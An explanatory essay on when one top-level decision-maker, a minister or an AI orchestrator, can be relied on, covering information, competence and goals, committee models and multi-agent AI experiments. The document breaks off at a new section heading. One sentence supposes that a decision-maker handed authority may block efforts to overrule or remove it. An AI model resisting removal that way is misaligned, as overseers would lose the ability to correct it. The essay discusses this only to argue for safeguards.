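# When a single top-level decision-maker can be relied on: information, competence and goals

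## What it means to rely on one decision-maker

A top-level decision-maker is the one person or system whose decisions are final within an organisation, a state or a group of AI agents (programs, usually built on a language model, that act on their own to carry out tasks). Examples include a general commanding an army and a chief executive. Relying on such a decision-maker means accepting a decision without working it out again oneself.

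Suppose the harvest has failed in part of a country, the relief ministry doesn't have enough grain for everyone, and the minister alone decides which districts get it. For the grain to reach the hungry, she has to know where they are. She also has to be able to turn that knowledge into a plan, working out how much each district needs, which roads can carry the lorries, and how free grain will affect prices in a market town. And she has to want to feed the hungry more than she wants anything else she could use the grain to get.

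### Three assumptions

Leaving a decision to a minister assumes three things about her. The first is that she has the information the decision depends on. The second is that she is competent, meaning she can use the available information to make decisions that achieve a given goal. The third is that her goals are aligned with those of the people she decides for, meaning she wants what they want, which is a matter of degree. Any one of these assumptions can fail while the other two hold.

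Suppose the minister is able and well-meaning, but the northern districts have reported a normal harvest when they have lost half of it. She sends the grain south, which would be a good plan if the reports were true. After 1880, British administrators in India tried to guard against this kind of failure by introducing the Famine Codes, which told local officials to watch for large drops in food production and rises in food prices. Besley and Burgess point out in *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness* that the codes did not ensure early action, and major famines followed in 1896–97, 1899–1900 and 1943.

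Now suppose the minister has accurate figures but misreads them. They show that the national food supply is close to normal, so she concludes that nobody can be starving and overlooks the labourers who cannot pay the new price. The economist Amartya Sen described the Bengal famine of 1943 roughly this way. He held that the government's estimate of the total supply was about right. A letter in The New York Review of Books quotes him on the "disastrous confusion" of assuming that there could be no famine without a large fall in supply. The letter's writer disagrees, and attributes the price rises of 1943 to serious crop failures the year before. If that is correct, the officials' figures were wrong, and Bengal looks more like a failure of information than of competence. Historians have argued over this for decades, which suggests that the two failures can be hard to tell apart even afterwards.

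In the last variation the minister knows where the hunger is, could relieve it, and sends the grain to districts that voted for her. Human Rights Watch (2003) accused the authorities in Zimbabwe of something similar, denying food to suspected supporters of the main opposition party and to people resettled on former commercial farms. The government ran a subsidised grain programme through the state Grain Marketing Board. According to Human Rights Watch's *Not Eligible*, favouritism was widespread in that programme and far less common in the international relief effort, so ignorance of where the hungry lived is an unlikely explanation. The government denied the charge, and Voice of America reported that its spokesman called Human Rights Watch a tool of the British government.

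In all three cases, a hungry district gets no grain, but the remedies have little in common. Better reporting from the districts would correct the first minister's mistake but do little for the second. It would make matters worse under the third, who could use more accurate reports of hunger to decide whom to starve.

### The top as agent and as principal

When one party makes decisions for another, economists call the first the agent and the second the principal. The minister is the citizens' agent, a company's directors are its shareholders' agents, and an AI system that books travel or edits files is its user's agent. Problems arise when the agent's goals differ from the principal's and the principal cannot see enough of what the agent knows or does to correct for the difference.

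Besley and Burgess built a small model of this relation around disaster relief, with three types of office-holder: altruistic ones, who always make the greatest possible effort for people in need; selfish ones, who make none; and opportunistic ones, who make an effort if it improves their chances of re-election. Voters cannot observe effort directly. They learn of it from the press or, if they are among the needy, from whether help arrives. In the model, opportunists work harder when more voters follow the news, when more of the vulnerable vote and when the incumbent has less of a built-in advantage. Besley and Burgess tested this on India's sixteen largest states from 1958 to 1992. State governments increased food distribution and relief spending more in response to crop losses where newspaper circulation was higher and elections put more pressure on incumbents. The study draws on changes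 over time as well as differences between states, so it does not rest only on comparisons with states like Kerala, which had both the highest circulation and the most food distribution per head. If the result is right, it may be enough that a minister wants to keep her job and that people can see what she does in it, even if she is not altruistic. Scholars have found this condition missing in China's famine of 1958–61.

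Anyone at the top is also a principal. The minister depends on district officers who report to her and carry out her orders, just as the citizens depend on her. An orchestrator (an AI agent that divides a task among other AI agents, checks their work and assembles the result) is likewise both its user's agent and the principal of the agents below it.

Problems with goals arise mainly between the minister and the citizens she answers to, who cannot easily tell whether she is feeding the hungry or her supporters. Lack of information is mainly a problem between her and the officers who report to her, because they have seen the fields and she has not. This division is rough, since officers also have goals, which are often why their reports are wrong, and voters lack information about the minister. But it helps an assessor decide where to look first. An interview with the minister may reveal something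 about her aims, but almost nothing about whether the northern districts report their harvests truthfully.

### Formal and real authority

A minister can sign an order that someone else effectively decided on. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their example of a company, shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose.

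In their model a principal and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is worth doing. The principal succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. If the principal knows the facts, she picks the project she likes best, which is worth B to her. If she does not, and the subordinate does, he recommends the project that he likes best, which is worth αB to her on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests agree. She accepts it. She could refuse, but choosing blindly might land her with something much worse. If neither knows anything, nothing happens. Her expected benefit is

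EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E),

where g(E) is the cost to her of finding out for herself.

In an invented example, the minister has time to look properly into one allocation in five (E = 0.2), while the district officer knows his district nine times in ten (e = 0.9). She then makes 20% of the decisions, the officer in effect makes 72%, and the remaining 8% lapse. If his preferred plan is worth half as much to her as her own, she gets 56% of the best possible result before counting her own effort. If it is worth nine-tenths as much, she gets about 85%. Although every order is issued in her name, how well the ministry does here depends mostly on how closely the officers' interests match hers.

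Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency, both common at the top, among the conditions that shift real authority to subordinates. A decision-maker with too many matters to settle, or too little time for each, still has the right to overrule subordinates but no longer knows enough to use it. An assessor who examines only the person with formal authority may therefore miss the people who actually make the decisions.

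### What "reliable" can mean

People who call a decision-maker reliable may mean that its average result is good, that its results vary little, or that its chance of disaster is low. The same candidates can rank differently on these three measures. In the invented figures below, each minister serves for many seasons. The score is the share of hungry people who get grain, and a disaster is a season in which fewer than half do.

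| Minister | Results | Average | Spread (standard deviation) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% in nineteen seasons of twenty, 10% in the other | 91% | 18.5 points | 5% |
| B | 95% in half the seasons, 65% in the rest | 80% | 15 points | 0% |
| C | 45% every season | 45% | 0 points | 100% |

A has the best average, C the smallest spread and B the lowest chance of disaster. Nobody would choose C, which is a reason not to treat consistency as a virtue on its own. The choice between A and B is harder and depends on whether the country can recover from A's bad season. Even if it can, the people who starve in that season do not benefit from the nineteen good ones.

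The number of people who share authority affects how much results vary, even when it doesn't change the average. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, compares a society to a fortune looked after by investment managers. If the fortune is split equally among four equally able managers who act independently, the expected return stays the same but the standard deviation halves, because one manager's blunder affects only a quarter of the money. With a single manager, the result depends on who that manager is, and Sah illustrates this by contrasting Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore with Idi Amin of Uganda. He adds that some losses are self-reinforcing, since a ruler who pushes a country below a certain level of wealth or credit can damage its performance for many years. *Democracy and the variability of economic performance* (Almeida and Ferreira, 2002) tested the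 conjecture against growth rates and found more variation in more centralised societies, both between countries and within them. The best and the worst performers were both more likely to be autocracies. Sah did not claim that the averages are equal in practice, so this work doesn't settle which arrangement does better on average.

Similar distinctions matter for AI agents, whose developers usually report an average success rate. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models on two sets of tasks, general assistant work and simulated customer service, and repeated each task five times. They score consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that always solves the same 90 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other ten scores 1. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task has the same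 average success rate but scores 0.64, and its owner cannot learn which tasks not to give it. Across models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, accuracy rose considerably, but overall reliability rose only a little.

Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the same pattern in agents generally, with most failures harmless and a few catastrophic. A separate safety score can also hide rare, severe failures. Theirs multiplies the probability of breaking a rule by the average severity and subtracts the result from 1, so an agent that commits a minor violation (severity 0.25) on 4% of tasks gets the same 0.99 as one that commits a grave violation (severity 1) on 1%. They also report the two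 components separately, and these are more useful than the combined score when no one will catch the decision-maker's mistakes. They say that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but still be unacceptable acting on its own.

### Why have one decision-maker at all

Because of these risks, leaving the last word to one person needs justification. Alexander Hamilton gave the classic statement of two reasons for it in *The Federalist 70* (1788), where he argued for a single American president. The first is speed. "Decision, activity, secrecy, dispatch", he wrote, mark the proceedings of one man more than those of any larger number. The second is clear responsibility. In New York the governor shared the power of appointment with a council. After a scandalous appointment, the governor blamed the council, the council blamed his nomination,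 and the public could not tell whom to punish. Hamilton did not extend the argument to legislatures, where he thought that haste was more often harmful and disagreement improved deliberation. He was campaigning, and he admitted that little could be learned from the experience of other nations, so his essay is better as a list of reasons than as proof. Clear responsibility is also useful only if someone can see the result and remove the person at fault.

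Organisation theorists stress coordination as the reason to rely on one decision-maker. In *Computers, Decision Making and Centralisation*, Moynihan (1985) calls a structure centralised when all power to decide rests at a single point, ultimately with one individual. He describes this as the tightest way to coordinate decisions, since they all pass through one brain. If ten districts share one railway line, for example, someone has to decide whose grain travels first. Sah accepts that centralising brings such gains but thinks they are limited, because coordination requires error-prone communication and makes each decision wait for others.

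Another reason to rely on one decision-maker is consistency. One minister can apply the same measure of need to every district, whereas ten commissioners might each use a different one. This consistency comes fairly naturally to a human being, but an AI agent can give different answers to the same case on different runs, so putting a single agent in charge does not guarantee consistency.

These reasons do not include the stronger claim that one person judges better than several. Philosophers have often made that claim but disagreed about what the person needs. Plato ranked rule by the best as the highest political system and tyranny as the lowest. In *Politics*, Aristotle asked that holders of the highest offices have loyalty to the constitution, administrative capacity and virtue. Where no candidate had all three, he advised choosing a general for skill, which is rare, and a steward for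 virtue, since the knowledge a steward needs is common. He did not list information as a separate requirement. Friedrich Hayek later based his case against the control of society on the limits of what anyone can know. Max Weber observed that officials who own none of the machinery of administration can still control much of it. In 1951, Herbert Simon defined authority by the subordinate's acceptance of the superior's choice. Economists developed principal-agent theory from the 1970s.

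Anyone judging a particular candidate should first ask whether the decision needs one person at all, or whether several would make fewer or less serious mistakes. If one person is to decide, the next questions are whether the necessary knowledge can reach the top and whether subordinates will report it truthfully. These come before competence, because a bad record is weak evidence of incompetence if the person was given false reports. Competence should in turn be assessed before goals, since harmful decisions cast doubt on what a person wants only if that person was informed and able. An AI agent can be tested before it takes charge, including in trials that would be impractical or unethical with a minister. Only after these assessments is it sensible to settle how much authority to hand over, which economists have studied with models of delegation, and how to handle decisions that must be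 made in minutes. The power to overrule or remove the decision-maker has to be in place before the handover, because afterwards the decision-maker may be able to block it.

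## Comparing one decision-maker with several

Suppose the relief ministry has to accept or reject offers from grain suppliers. Some suppliers will deliver on time, others will take the deposit and deliver nothing, and officials can't always tell which is which. The minister could leave each offer to one official, or she could ask two and buy either only if both agree or if at least one does. In a model the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz developed in the 1980s, at least one of the two-official arrangements does at least as well as a single official, as long as the officials are equally able, judge independently, and consulting a second one takes no extra time or money. A single decision-maker can therefore be better than both arrangements only when one of those conditions fails.

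### One reviewer or two

In Sah and Stiglitz's model, from *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), every proposal is either good or bad. A reviewer approves a good proposal with probability p1 and a bad one with probability p2. Reviewers make mistakes in both directions, but p1 is larger than p2, so an approval is some evidence that the proposal is good. Reviewers tell each other only yes or no, because Sah and Stiglitz assume that people cannot pass on everything they know.

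Under joint approval, a proposal passes only if both reviewers approve it. If each approves it with probability p, it passes with probability p². Under separate approval, a proposal that the first reviewer turns down goes to the second, who can still accept it, so the overall probability of passing is p + (1 − p)p = p(2 − p). Compared with one reviewer, joint approval leads to fewer wrong acceptances (approving something bad) but more wrong rejections (turning down something good), and separate approval does the reverse.

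Which arrangement is better depends on what the two mistakes cost. Let G be the average gain per proposal received if the ministry accepted all the good ones, and L the average loss per proposal received if it accepted all the bad ones. The expected values are:

- one reviewer: p1G − p2L
- joint approval: p1²G − p2²L
- separate approval: p1(2 − p1)G − p2(2 − p2)L

Subtracting joint approval from one reviewer leaves

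D = p1(1 − p1)G − p2(1 − p2)L,

and subtracting one reviewer from separate approval leaves the same D. If D is positive, separate approval beats one reviewer, and one reviewer beats joint approval. If D is negative, the order is reversed. One reviewer is always exactly halfway between the two and so is never strictly best.

Sah and Stiglitz explain this result by asking what to do when two reviewers disagree. They disagree about a good proposal with probability 2p1(1 − p1) and about a bad one with probability 2p2(1 − p2), so accepting every disputed proposal is worth 2D. If D is positive, a proposal should need only one approval, and if D is negative, it should need both. With a single reviewer, the outcome of a proposal the two would dispute depends on which of them happens to receive it, which is no better than tossing a coin.

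Suppose p1 is 0.8 and p2 is 0.2, half the offers are good, and each good one is worth 1, so that G is 0.5. If a bad offer loses 3, then L is 1.5 and D is −0.16. One official earns the ministry 0.10 per offer and joint approval earns 0.26, while separate approval loses 0.06, which is worse than rejecting every offer. If a bad offer loses only 0.5, D is +0.04 and the values are 0.35 for one official, 0.31 for joint approval and 0.39 for separate approval. An official should need a colleague's agreement when mistakes could ruin the ministry, but a second person should be able to approve offers separately when the main danger is missing good ones.

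Which arrangement is better also depends on how readily the reviewers approve. Sah and Stiglitz (1984) show in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* that when G equals L, separate approval is better if p1 + p2 is less than 1, and joint approval is better if it is more than 1. Separate approval therefore suits overcautious reviewers, because either can say yes alone, while credulous reviewers do better when both must agree.

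All this assumes that p1 and p2 are fixed, but an official who knows that a colleague will check the file may read it less carefully. If both officials do this, joint approval could be worse than review by one careful official.

### Committees and majorities

In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) extend the model to a committee of n members that accepts a proposal if at least k of them approve. The probability of acceptance is the sum, for every j from k to n, of

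C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j),

where C(n, j) is the number of ways of choosing j members out of n. The table applies this to the grain offers and adds a case in which a bad offer loses 5.

| Who must approve | Good offers accepted | Bad offers accepted | Value if a bad offer loses 0.5 | Value if it loses 3 | Value if it loses 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One official | 80% | 20% | 0.35 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
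| Both of two | 64% | 4% | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Either of two | 96% | 36% | 0.39 | −0.06 | −0.42 |
| Any two of three | 90% | 10% | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| All of three | 51% | 1% | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

A majority vote among three such officials makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than one official does. No arrangement of two officials can achieve this. Majority voting is the best rule for the committee of three as long as L is between a quarter of G and four times G. Outside that range, the best rule is either to require unanimity or to accept a single yes.

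The Marquis de Condorcet published the best-known result about majorities in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a question with one right answer and voters who are each more likely to be right than wrong. If they vote independently, the majority is more likely to be right than any one of them, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. With three voters who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78.4% of the time, and with five it is right 83.7% of the time. If voters are each more likely to be wrong than right, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. With three voters who are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35.2% of the time.

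Organisations can also combine the two kinds of approval. Suppose the ministry has two pairs of officials, and buys if both members of either pair approve. A proposal then passes with probability 1 − (1 − p²)². The ministry accepts 87% of the good offers and 8% of the bad ones, again doing better than one official in both respects. If each of the four officials is replaced by such a group of four, the figures become 94% and 1%. Sah and Stiglitz show that an organisation could in principle screen perfectly by continuing in this way, however fallible its reviewers are, and that only the cost prevents it. Michael Christensen and Thorbjørn Knudsen have since studied how to design such mixed structures more generally.

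### When reviewers make the same mistakes

These results depend on the reviewers making their mistakes independently, which they often do not. Three officials who read the same false harvest report will probably all reach the same wrong conclusion.

Voting helps less when the voters rely on the same source. Suppose that in half of all cases the three voters share one source and give the same answer, which is right 70% of the time, and in the other half they judge independently. The majority is then right in 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 78.4% = 74.2% of cases, so its gain over one voter is half what it would be if they always judged independently. If they always share the source, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as one voter. Even with a million voters, the majority would be right at most 85% of the time in the half-and-half case, because it would still be right only 70% of the time when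 they shared a source.

The same is true of joint and separate approval. If the two reviewers give the same answer in a share s of cases, and this is no more likely for good offers than for bad ones, the advantage of the better two-person arrangement over one reviewer shrinks from the size of D to (1 − s) times that. At s = 1, both arrangements reproduce the first reviewer's decision and add only the cost of the second. Anyone told that a committee has approved a plan should therefore ask where its members got their information, because a second official who visits the district adds more than five who reread the file.

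### What can justify a single decision-maker

A second reviewer who makes the same mistakes as the first is hardly worth paying. The cost of review can also justify using only one reviewer, but in the grain example it does so at most within a narrow range of costs. The first official accepts half the offers and rejects half, so under either two-person arrangement the second official reads only half of them. When a bad offer loses 0.5, those second readings add 0.04 per offer received, so two officials are better than one only if each reading costs less than 0.08. The ministry could also accept every offer unread, which earns 0.25 and is better than paying even one official once a reading costs more than 0.10. One official is therefore the best choice only when a reading costs between 0.08 and 0.10. When a bad offer loses 3, one official is never the best choice. Two officials who must agree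 are better until a reading costs about 0.17, and above that the ministry should stop buying.

The exact range depends on the invented numbers, but in general, when review takes a lot of time or money, that is a reason to do less of it and only sometimes a reason to have exactly one reviewer. The argument for a single reviewer is particularly weak for decisions important enough to reach the top, because a second opinion usually takes little time or money compared with what is at stake.

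Delay is a stronger reason not to seek a second opinion. Suppose waiting for the second official reduces the value of a good offer, for example because the grain arrives after people have begun to starve, while the loss from a bad offer stays the same. In both versions of the example, the second opinion stops being worthwhile once waiting halves the value of the delayed good offers. Large groups also take longer to confer. Sah and Stiglitz note that if the n members of a committee speak to the whole group in turn, the time needed grows in proportion to n, but if they confer in pairs, it grows in proportion to n(n − 1). Conferring in pairs takes six exchanges for three members and 90 for ten.

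A single decision-maker may also be much better than the available colleagues. To match a majority of five people who are each right 70% of the time, one person has to be right about 84% of the time. Adding weaker colleagues with equal votes to someone that good can make decisions worse. If someone who is right 90% of the time votes with two people who are right 70% of the time, the majority is right only 86.8% of the time. With four such colleagues the figure is 89%, still slightly below the expert alone. However, it is difficult to know in advance who the expert is. An organisation that relies on one person has no majority to limit the damage if it picks the wrong one, and its results vary more from one leader to the next.

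*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) treats the choice between one AI agent and several as a choice between spending a fixed computing budget on a single stronger agent and dividing it among weaker ones. If a third of the budget is enough to run an agent that is right 70% of the time, a single agent using the whole budget must be right more than 78.4% of the time to beat a majority vote of three. Sah and Stiglitz's comparison doesn't include this trade-off between ability and number, because their reviewers are equally good however many there are.

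According to Sah and Stiglitz, having the last word can put a minister at a disadvantage, even though she can appoint two independent reviewers and follow their verdict. Because she has the right to intervene, she is also expected to intervene when something goes wrong, so she has to collect the information she would need to do so. They think her organisation is equivalent to one in which others decide independently only if she firmly commits not to intervene.

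The last justification is that some tasks are hard to divide among several people. In the models above, reviewers judge a finished proposal, but a top-level decision-maker often must also draw up the plan. When each step depends on the one before, people working on separate parts must keep telling each other what has changed, and details get lost.

### Trials with groups of AI agents

Researchers can test the effect of dividing work more directly with AI agents than with ministries, because they can give the same tasks to one agent and to several copies of it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, did this with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of test tasks, 260 configurations in all. They compared a single agent with four kinds of group:

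- independent agents, whose answers a program joins together without comparing them or taking a vote
- an orchestrator in charge of three other agents
- three agents that debate with one another as equals
- a hybrid, with an orchestrator and some direct discussion among the agents below it

The table gives the average success rates for five of the six sets of tasks.

| Task | One agent | Orchestrator with three agents | Three agents debating |
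|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Fixing software faults | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

On financial analysis, the orchestrated group succeeded about 81% more often than the single agent. These questions divide well, since one agent could read regulatory news, another could read company filings, and a third could assess the effect on operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings. On planning, every kind of group did worse than one agent, by 39% for the hybrid and by 70% for the independent agents. In one of these tasks, a single agent looked up the recipe for a wall, moved the stone into place and crafted it. An orchestrator instead assigned the crafting to one agent and gave two others unnecessary jobs, researching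 the recipe and checking an inventory that all of them could already see.

Across all six sets of tasks, single agents succeeded 46.6% of the time, orchestrated groups 46.3% and debating groups 47.7%. On average, then, using a group made little difference to success, whether or not the group had a head. But for the same number of tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), the single agent completed about three times as many tasks as either kind of group.

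The study reports error-amplification factors of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for groups with an orchestrator. Kim and colleagues estimated these factors from records of the agents' work, to measure how much extra work results from failures of coordination. The factors do not measure failed tasks, so they do not show that an orchestrator prevents three-quarters of failures. Kim and colleagues estimate that groups fail at whole tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. On average, independent agents failed at 63.0% of tasks, groups with an orchestrator at 53.7% and single agents at 53.4%. Groups with an orchestrator therefore did better than independent agents, but no better than a single agent. The comparison does not test Condorcet's theorem, because the independent agents never voted.

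Kim and colleagues also fitted an equation to predict success from the model's ability, the number of tools, the number of agents and several measures of coordination. It accounts for a modest share, about 37%, of the variation in success among configurations left out of the fit (R squared 0.373). The measures of coordination add very little, since a simpler version using only ability, tools and number of agents reaches 0.360. Error amplification had no statistically significant effect of its own. The equation is better at ranking arrangements than at predicting scores, and the arrangement it ranked first was the best one for 87% of the configurations left out. However, when they applied it to three newer models on web research, it ranked the hybrid first every time, and the hybrid was never best.

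In one of their tests, they paired a strong and a weak model from the same company on web research. For all three companies, the pair did better with the weak model as orchestrator and the strong one working under it than with the roles reversed. The differences were only two to five percentage points on 100 tasks, so they could be due to chance. If they are real, they fit Aghion and Tirole's point that the quality of decisions can depend more on who holds the information than on who has formal authority.

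### Later tests of the AI results

Kim and colleagues used the same equation to derive a rule of thumb that adding agents helps when a single agent succeeds on less than about 45% of tasks and hurts when it succeeds on more. The interaction behind this threshold is not statistically significant once the analysis accounts for having only six sets of tasks. The rule held in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task they checked, though they used only 20 tasks for each.

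Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. They compared a single agent with a group of three: an orchestrator that spoke to the customer, an agent that worked the database and an adviser on company policy. The group did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and business that passed their technical checks, and tied in the other. In two of these combinations the single agent succeeded only about a third of the time, so under the rule a group should have helped, but it did worse by 13 and 22 percentage points. Each group had a token limit, but even without it the group at best matched the single agent, at 5.5 times the cost. A group clearly did better only once, by 10 points, when Yang and Shi changed the model that played the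 airline's customers.

The main purpose of dividing the labour was to prevent wrongful changes to the database. Single agents made such changes in 55 of 1,950 conversations and groups in 43, too small a difference to count as an improvement. Cases in which agents failed to make a change they should have made rose from 126 with single agents to 268 with groups, and another 666 conversations ended because the group had used up its budget. In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, adding agents brought the disadvantage of joint approval, since more good actions were left undone, but did not detectably reduce bad ones.

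This is weaker evidence against orchestrators in general than it looks, because the orchestrator never saw the descriptions of the database tools and so gave orders without knowing what its subordinate could do. About 13% of its orders named tools that did not exist, and the database agent carried out only a quarter of all orders exactly as given. When Yang and Shi showed the orchestrator the descriptions in a small trial, the agent carried out 13 of 18 orders unchanged, but they did not repeat the full experiment. Part of the loss may therefore have come from the orchestrator's lack of information rather than from having an orchestrator.

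Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect single agents to do well. A single agent can see all the relevant information, while agents in a group work from messages based on it. Those messages cannot contain more information about the right answer than the original material, so a single agent that uses the original perfectly can do at least as well as any group that has to work from the messages. Tran and Kiela also compared one agent with five kinds of group on questions that require combining several facts, giving each side the same reasoning budget. The single agent was best, or statistically tied for best, at every budget except the smallest, which was too small for useful reasoning.

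The argument holds only if the single agent can use everything it sees and has all the information to begin with. Language models often miss things in long or cluttered material, which gives groups a chance to catch up. The single agent had all the information in these tests, but a minister rarely does. Tran and Kiela's result therefore does not conflict with Sah and Stiglitz's, whose reviewers each know something they cannot fully pass on.

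Better ways of sharing information may change the results for AI agents as well. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), agents publish findings to a shared store and cite one another's messages, and nobody assigns the work. In its experiments, gains continued up to 128 agents, and the paper attributes the diminishing returns in earlier studies to agents having to read too many messages. On web research, the share of correct answers that relied on a document only another agent had opened rose from 9% with two agents to 24% with eight. If an agent fails in this system, the group loses only that agent's contribution, because no other agent is waiting for it. In a group with an orchestrator, by contrast, every result passes through the agent at the top.

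## Finding out whether the necessary knowledge can reach the top

If every decision passes through one person, its quality depends partly on the information that reaches her. Even when her subordinates are honest, a report may omit the detail that mattered, sit unread on her desk or arrive after the situation has changed. An assessor can check this by listing, for a few recent decisions, the facts each one depended on, who knew them first, and when and in what form they reached her.

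### Knowledge of time and place

Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) gives the best-known argument that much of this knowledge cannot reach the top, in the case of planning a whole economy from one office. Hayek granted that well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge. But economic decisions also depend on what he called "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is standing idle or which ship is about to sail half empty. Almost everyone knows some such facts that nobody else does.

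Hayek thought that a central office could not simply collect this knowledge, because the office works with statistics. Compiling statistics means adding together things that differ in location, quality and other respects, and a decision may depend on those differences. Suppose the relief ministry's tables correctly show 400 tonnes of grain in the northern warehouses, but 100 tonnes are damp and another 150 are behind a broken bridge. The minister plans for 400 tonnes, although the warehouse keeper knows he can deliver only 150. Such circumstances also keep changing, so Hayek concluded that the decisions that depend on them had to be left to the "man on the spot".

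Hayek also pointed out that the main limit of this conclusion is how little the man on the spot knows about everywhere else. In a market, he argued, prices make up for this. If a source of tin disappears, the price rises, and users economise without needing to know why. But nobody charges for relief grain, so a district officer surrounded by hungry people can't learn from prices that another district is hungrier, and someone has to compare the two.

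Hayek's argument is also weaker where little changes. He accepted that central planning would be much easier if planners could fix detailed plans for long periods and keep to them. And some of his examples have dated, because local knowledge can now be easy to send. A shipping company, for instance, can record the free space on every vessel and send the figure anywhere in seconds.

### Knowledge that does not fit into figures

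Researchers who study bank lending distinguish hard information from soft information by how easily it can be passed on. Filomeni, Udell and Zazzaro (2016) describe hard information as objective, quantitative data, such as balance-sheet ratios and repayment records, that people can communicate at a distance without material loss of content. Soft information is the subjective knowledge that loan officers build up by meeting borrowers repeatedly. The tonnage behind the broken bridge is hard information that the ministry's tables happened to leave out, while a district officer's impression that villagers are worse off than they admit is soft information.

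Liberti and Mian (2008), in *Estimating the Effect of Hierarchies on Information Use*, measured what happens to both kinds as a decision moves up an organisation. They obtained the 1998 credit files of all 424 corporate clients of a large multinational bank in Argentina. For each client, a loan officer collected audited financial figures and also visited the firm, interviewed its managers and graded it from 1 to 7 on 18 points. A 5 for professionalism, for example, meant that the firm had professionals in all key positions. The file then went to one of five levels for approval, the lowest being the loan officer himself. The bank's rules set the level before the officer began his detailed enquiries.

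At the two lowest levels, a firm whose grades were one standard deviation higher received about 50% more credit, and better audited figures made no measurable difference after accounting for the grades. At the three higher levels, better grades made almost no difference, but a firm whose audited figures were one standard deviation higher received more than twice as much credit. Liberti and Mian suggest that loan officers who expected to decide for themselves, or with a close colleague, may already have factored the audited figures into their grades.

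The bank sent larger and riskier applications to higher levels, and audited figures might be more informative about such firms. Liberti and Mian therefore compared firms that the same loan officer had investigated, and controlled for the 19 characteristics the bank used to assign applications to levels. The difference between the levels remained. They also thought that deliberate distortion of grades by officers was unlikely to be the main cause.

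The change came abruptly at the third level, and distance may explain why. Approvers at the second level always worked in the same branch as the loan officer, while those at the fourth and fifth never did. At the third level, the approver worked in the same branch for 17 firms and elsewhere for 37. The distant third-level approvers relied more on audited figures. They also appeared to rely less on grades, but this difference was smaller than its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. Higher approvers gave more weight to grades from officers with at least seven years at the bank, which suggests that familiarity helps, but the result is no longer statistically significant if officers are divided at the median of six years.

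The grades reached the top of the bank without difficulty, but the senior officers apparently couldn't tell how much to trust a particular officer's 5. They may have been right to give it little weight. Liberti and Mian found no systematic difference in later defaults or profits between firms approved at high and low levels, but Argentina's 2001 economic crisis makes those outcomes a poor test, so it is unclear whether the bank lost anything.

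An assessor should therefore look for cases in which the figures looked normal but the local officer was worried, and check whether the minister ever acted on the worry. It is not enough that local judgements appear in her papers. If she never acted on such a worry, it may help to let her talk to the officers directly, or to let them decide. Missing hard information is easier to supply. In Yang and Shi's experiment, the AI orchestrator that ordered its subordinate to use tools that did not exist mainly needed a list of available tools.

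### Whether an order arrives in time

Knowledge that reaches the top may still arrive too late. Let r be the time a report takes to arrive, d the time needed to decide and s the time needed to send the order back. If the situation takes a time T to change, the order is out of date on arrival when

r + d + s > T.

Suppose a relief convoy has to cross a river that keeps flooding the road. A report from the crossing takes 15 minutes to reach the ministry, officials need 20 minutes to choose a route, and the order takes 10 minutes to reach the drivers, for a total of 45 minutes. The order can arrive in time if the road opens or closes every two hours, but it is too late if the road does so every 30 minutes. An officer on the riverbank who needs five minutes to decide can still choose correctly then. Faster reporting alone would not help the ministry enough, because the whole process would still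 take 31 minutes if the report arrived in one.

The test overstates the centre's ability to respond in time, because changes rarely come at regular intervals. If they come at random, with an average time T between them, the probability that nothing changes before the order arrives is e^(−(r + d + s)/T). With an average of two hours between changes, the ministry's order has a 69% chance of arriving before the next change, and the officer's decision has a 96% chance. With an average of 30 minutes, the chances are 22% and 85%.

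Delays also grow when several people need decisions at once. A team that takes 20 minutes over each route can settle three an hour. If four convoys each ask for a route once an hour, the queue grows by one request every hour. After six hours, a new request waits two hours before anyone looks at it. An assessor who times the ministry on a quiet day will therefore underestimate its delays in an emergency.

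The test can give different results for different decisions made by the same person. The number of lorries each district needs may stay the same for a week, while the best road changes every half hour. The minister can then allocate the lorries and leave the choice of road to the officers travelling with them.

### When decisions have to fit together

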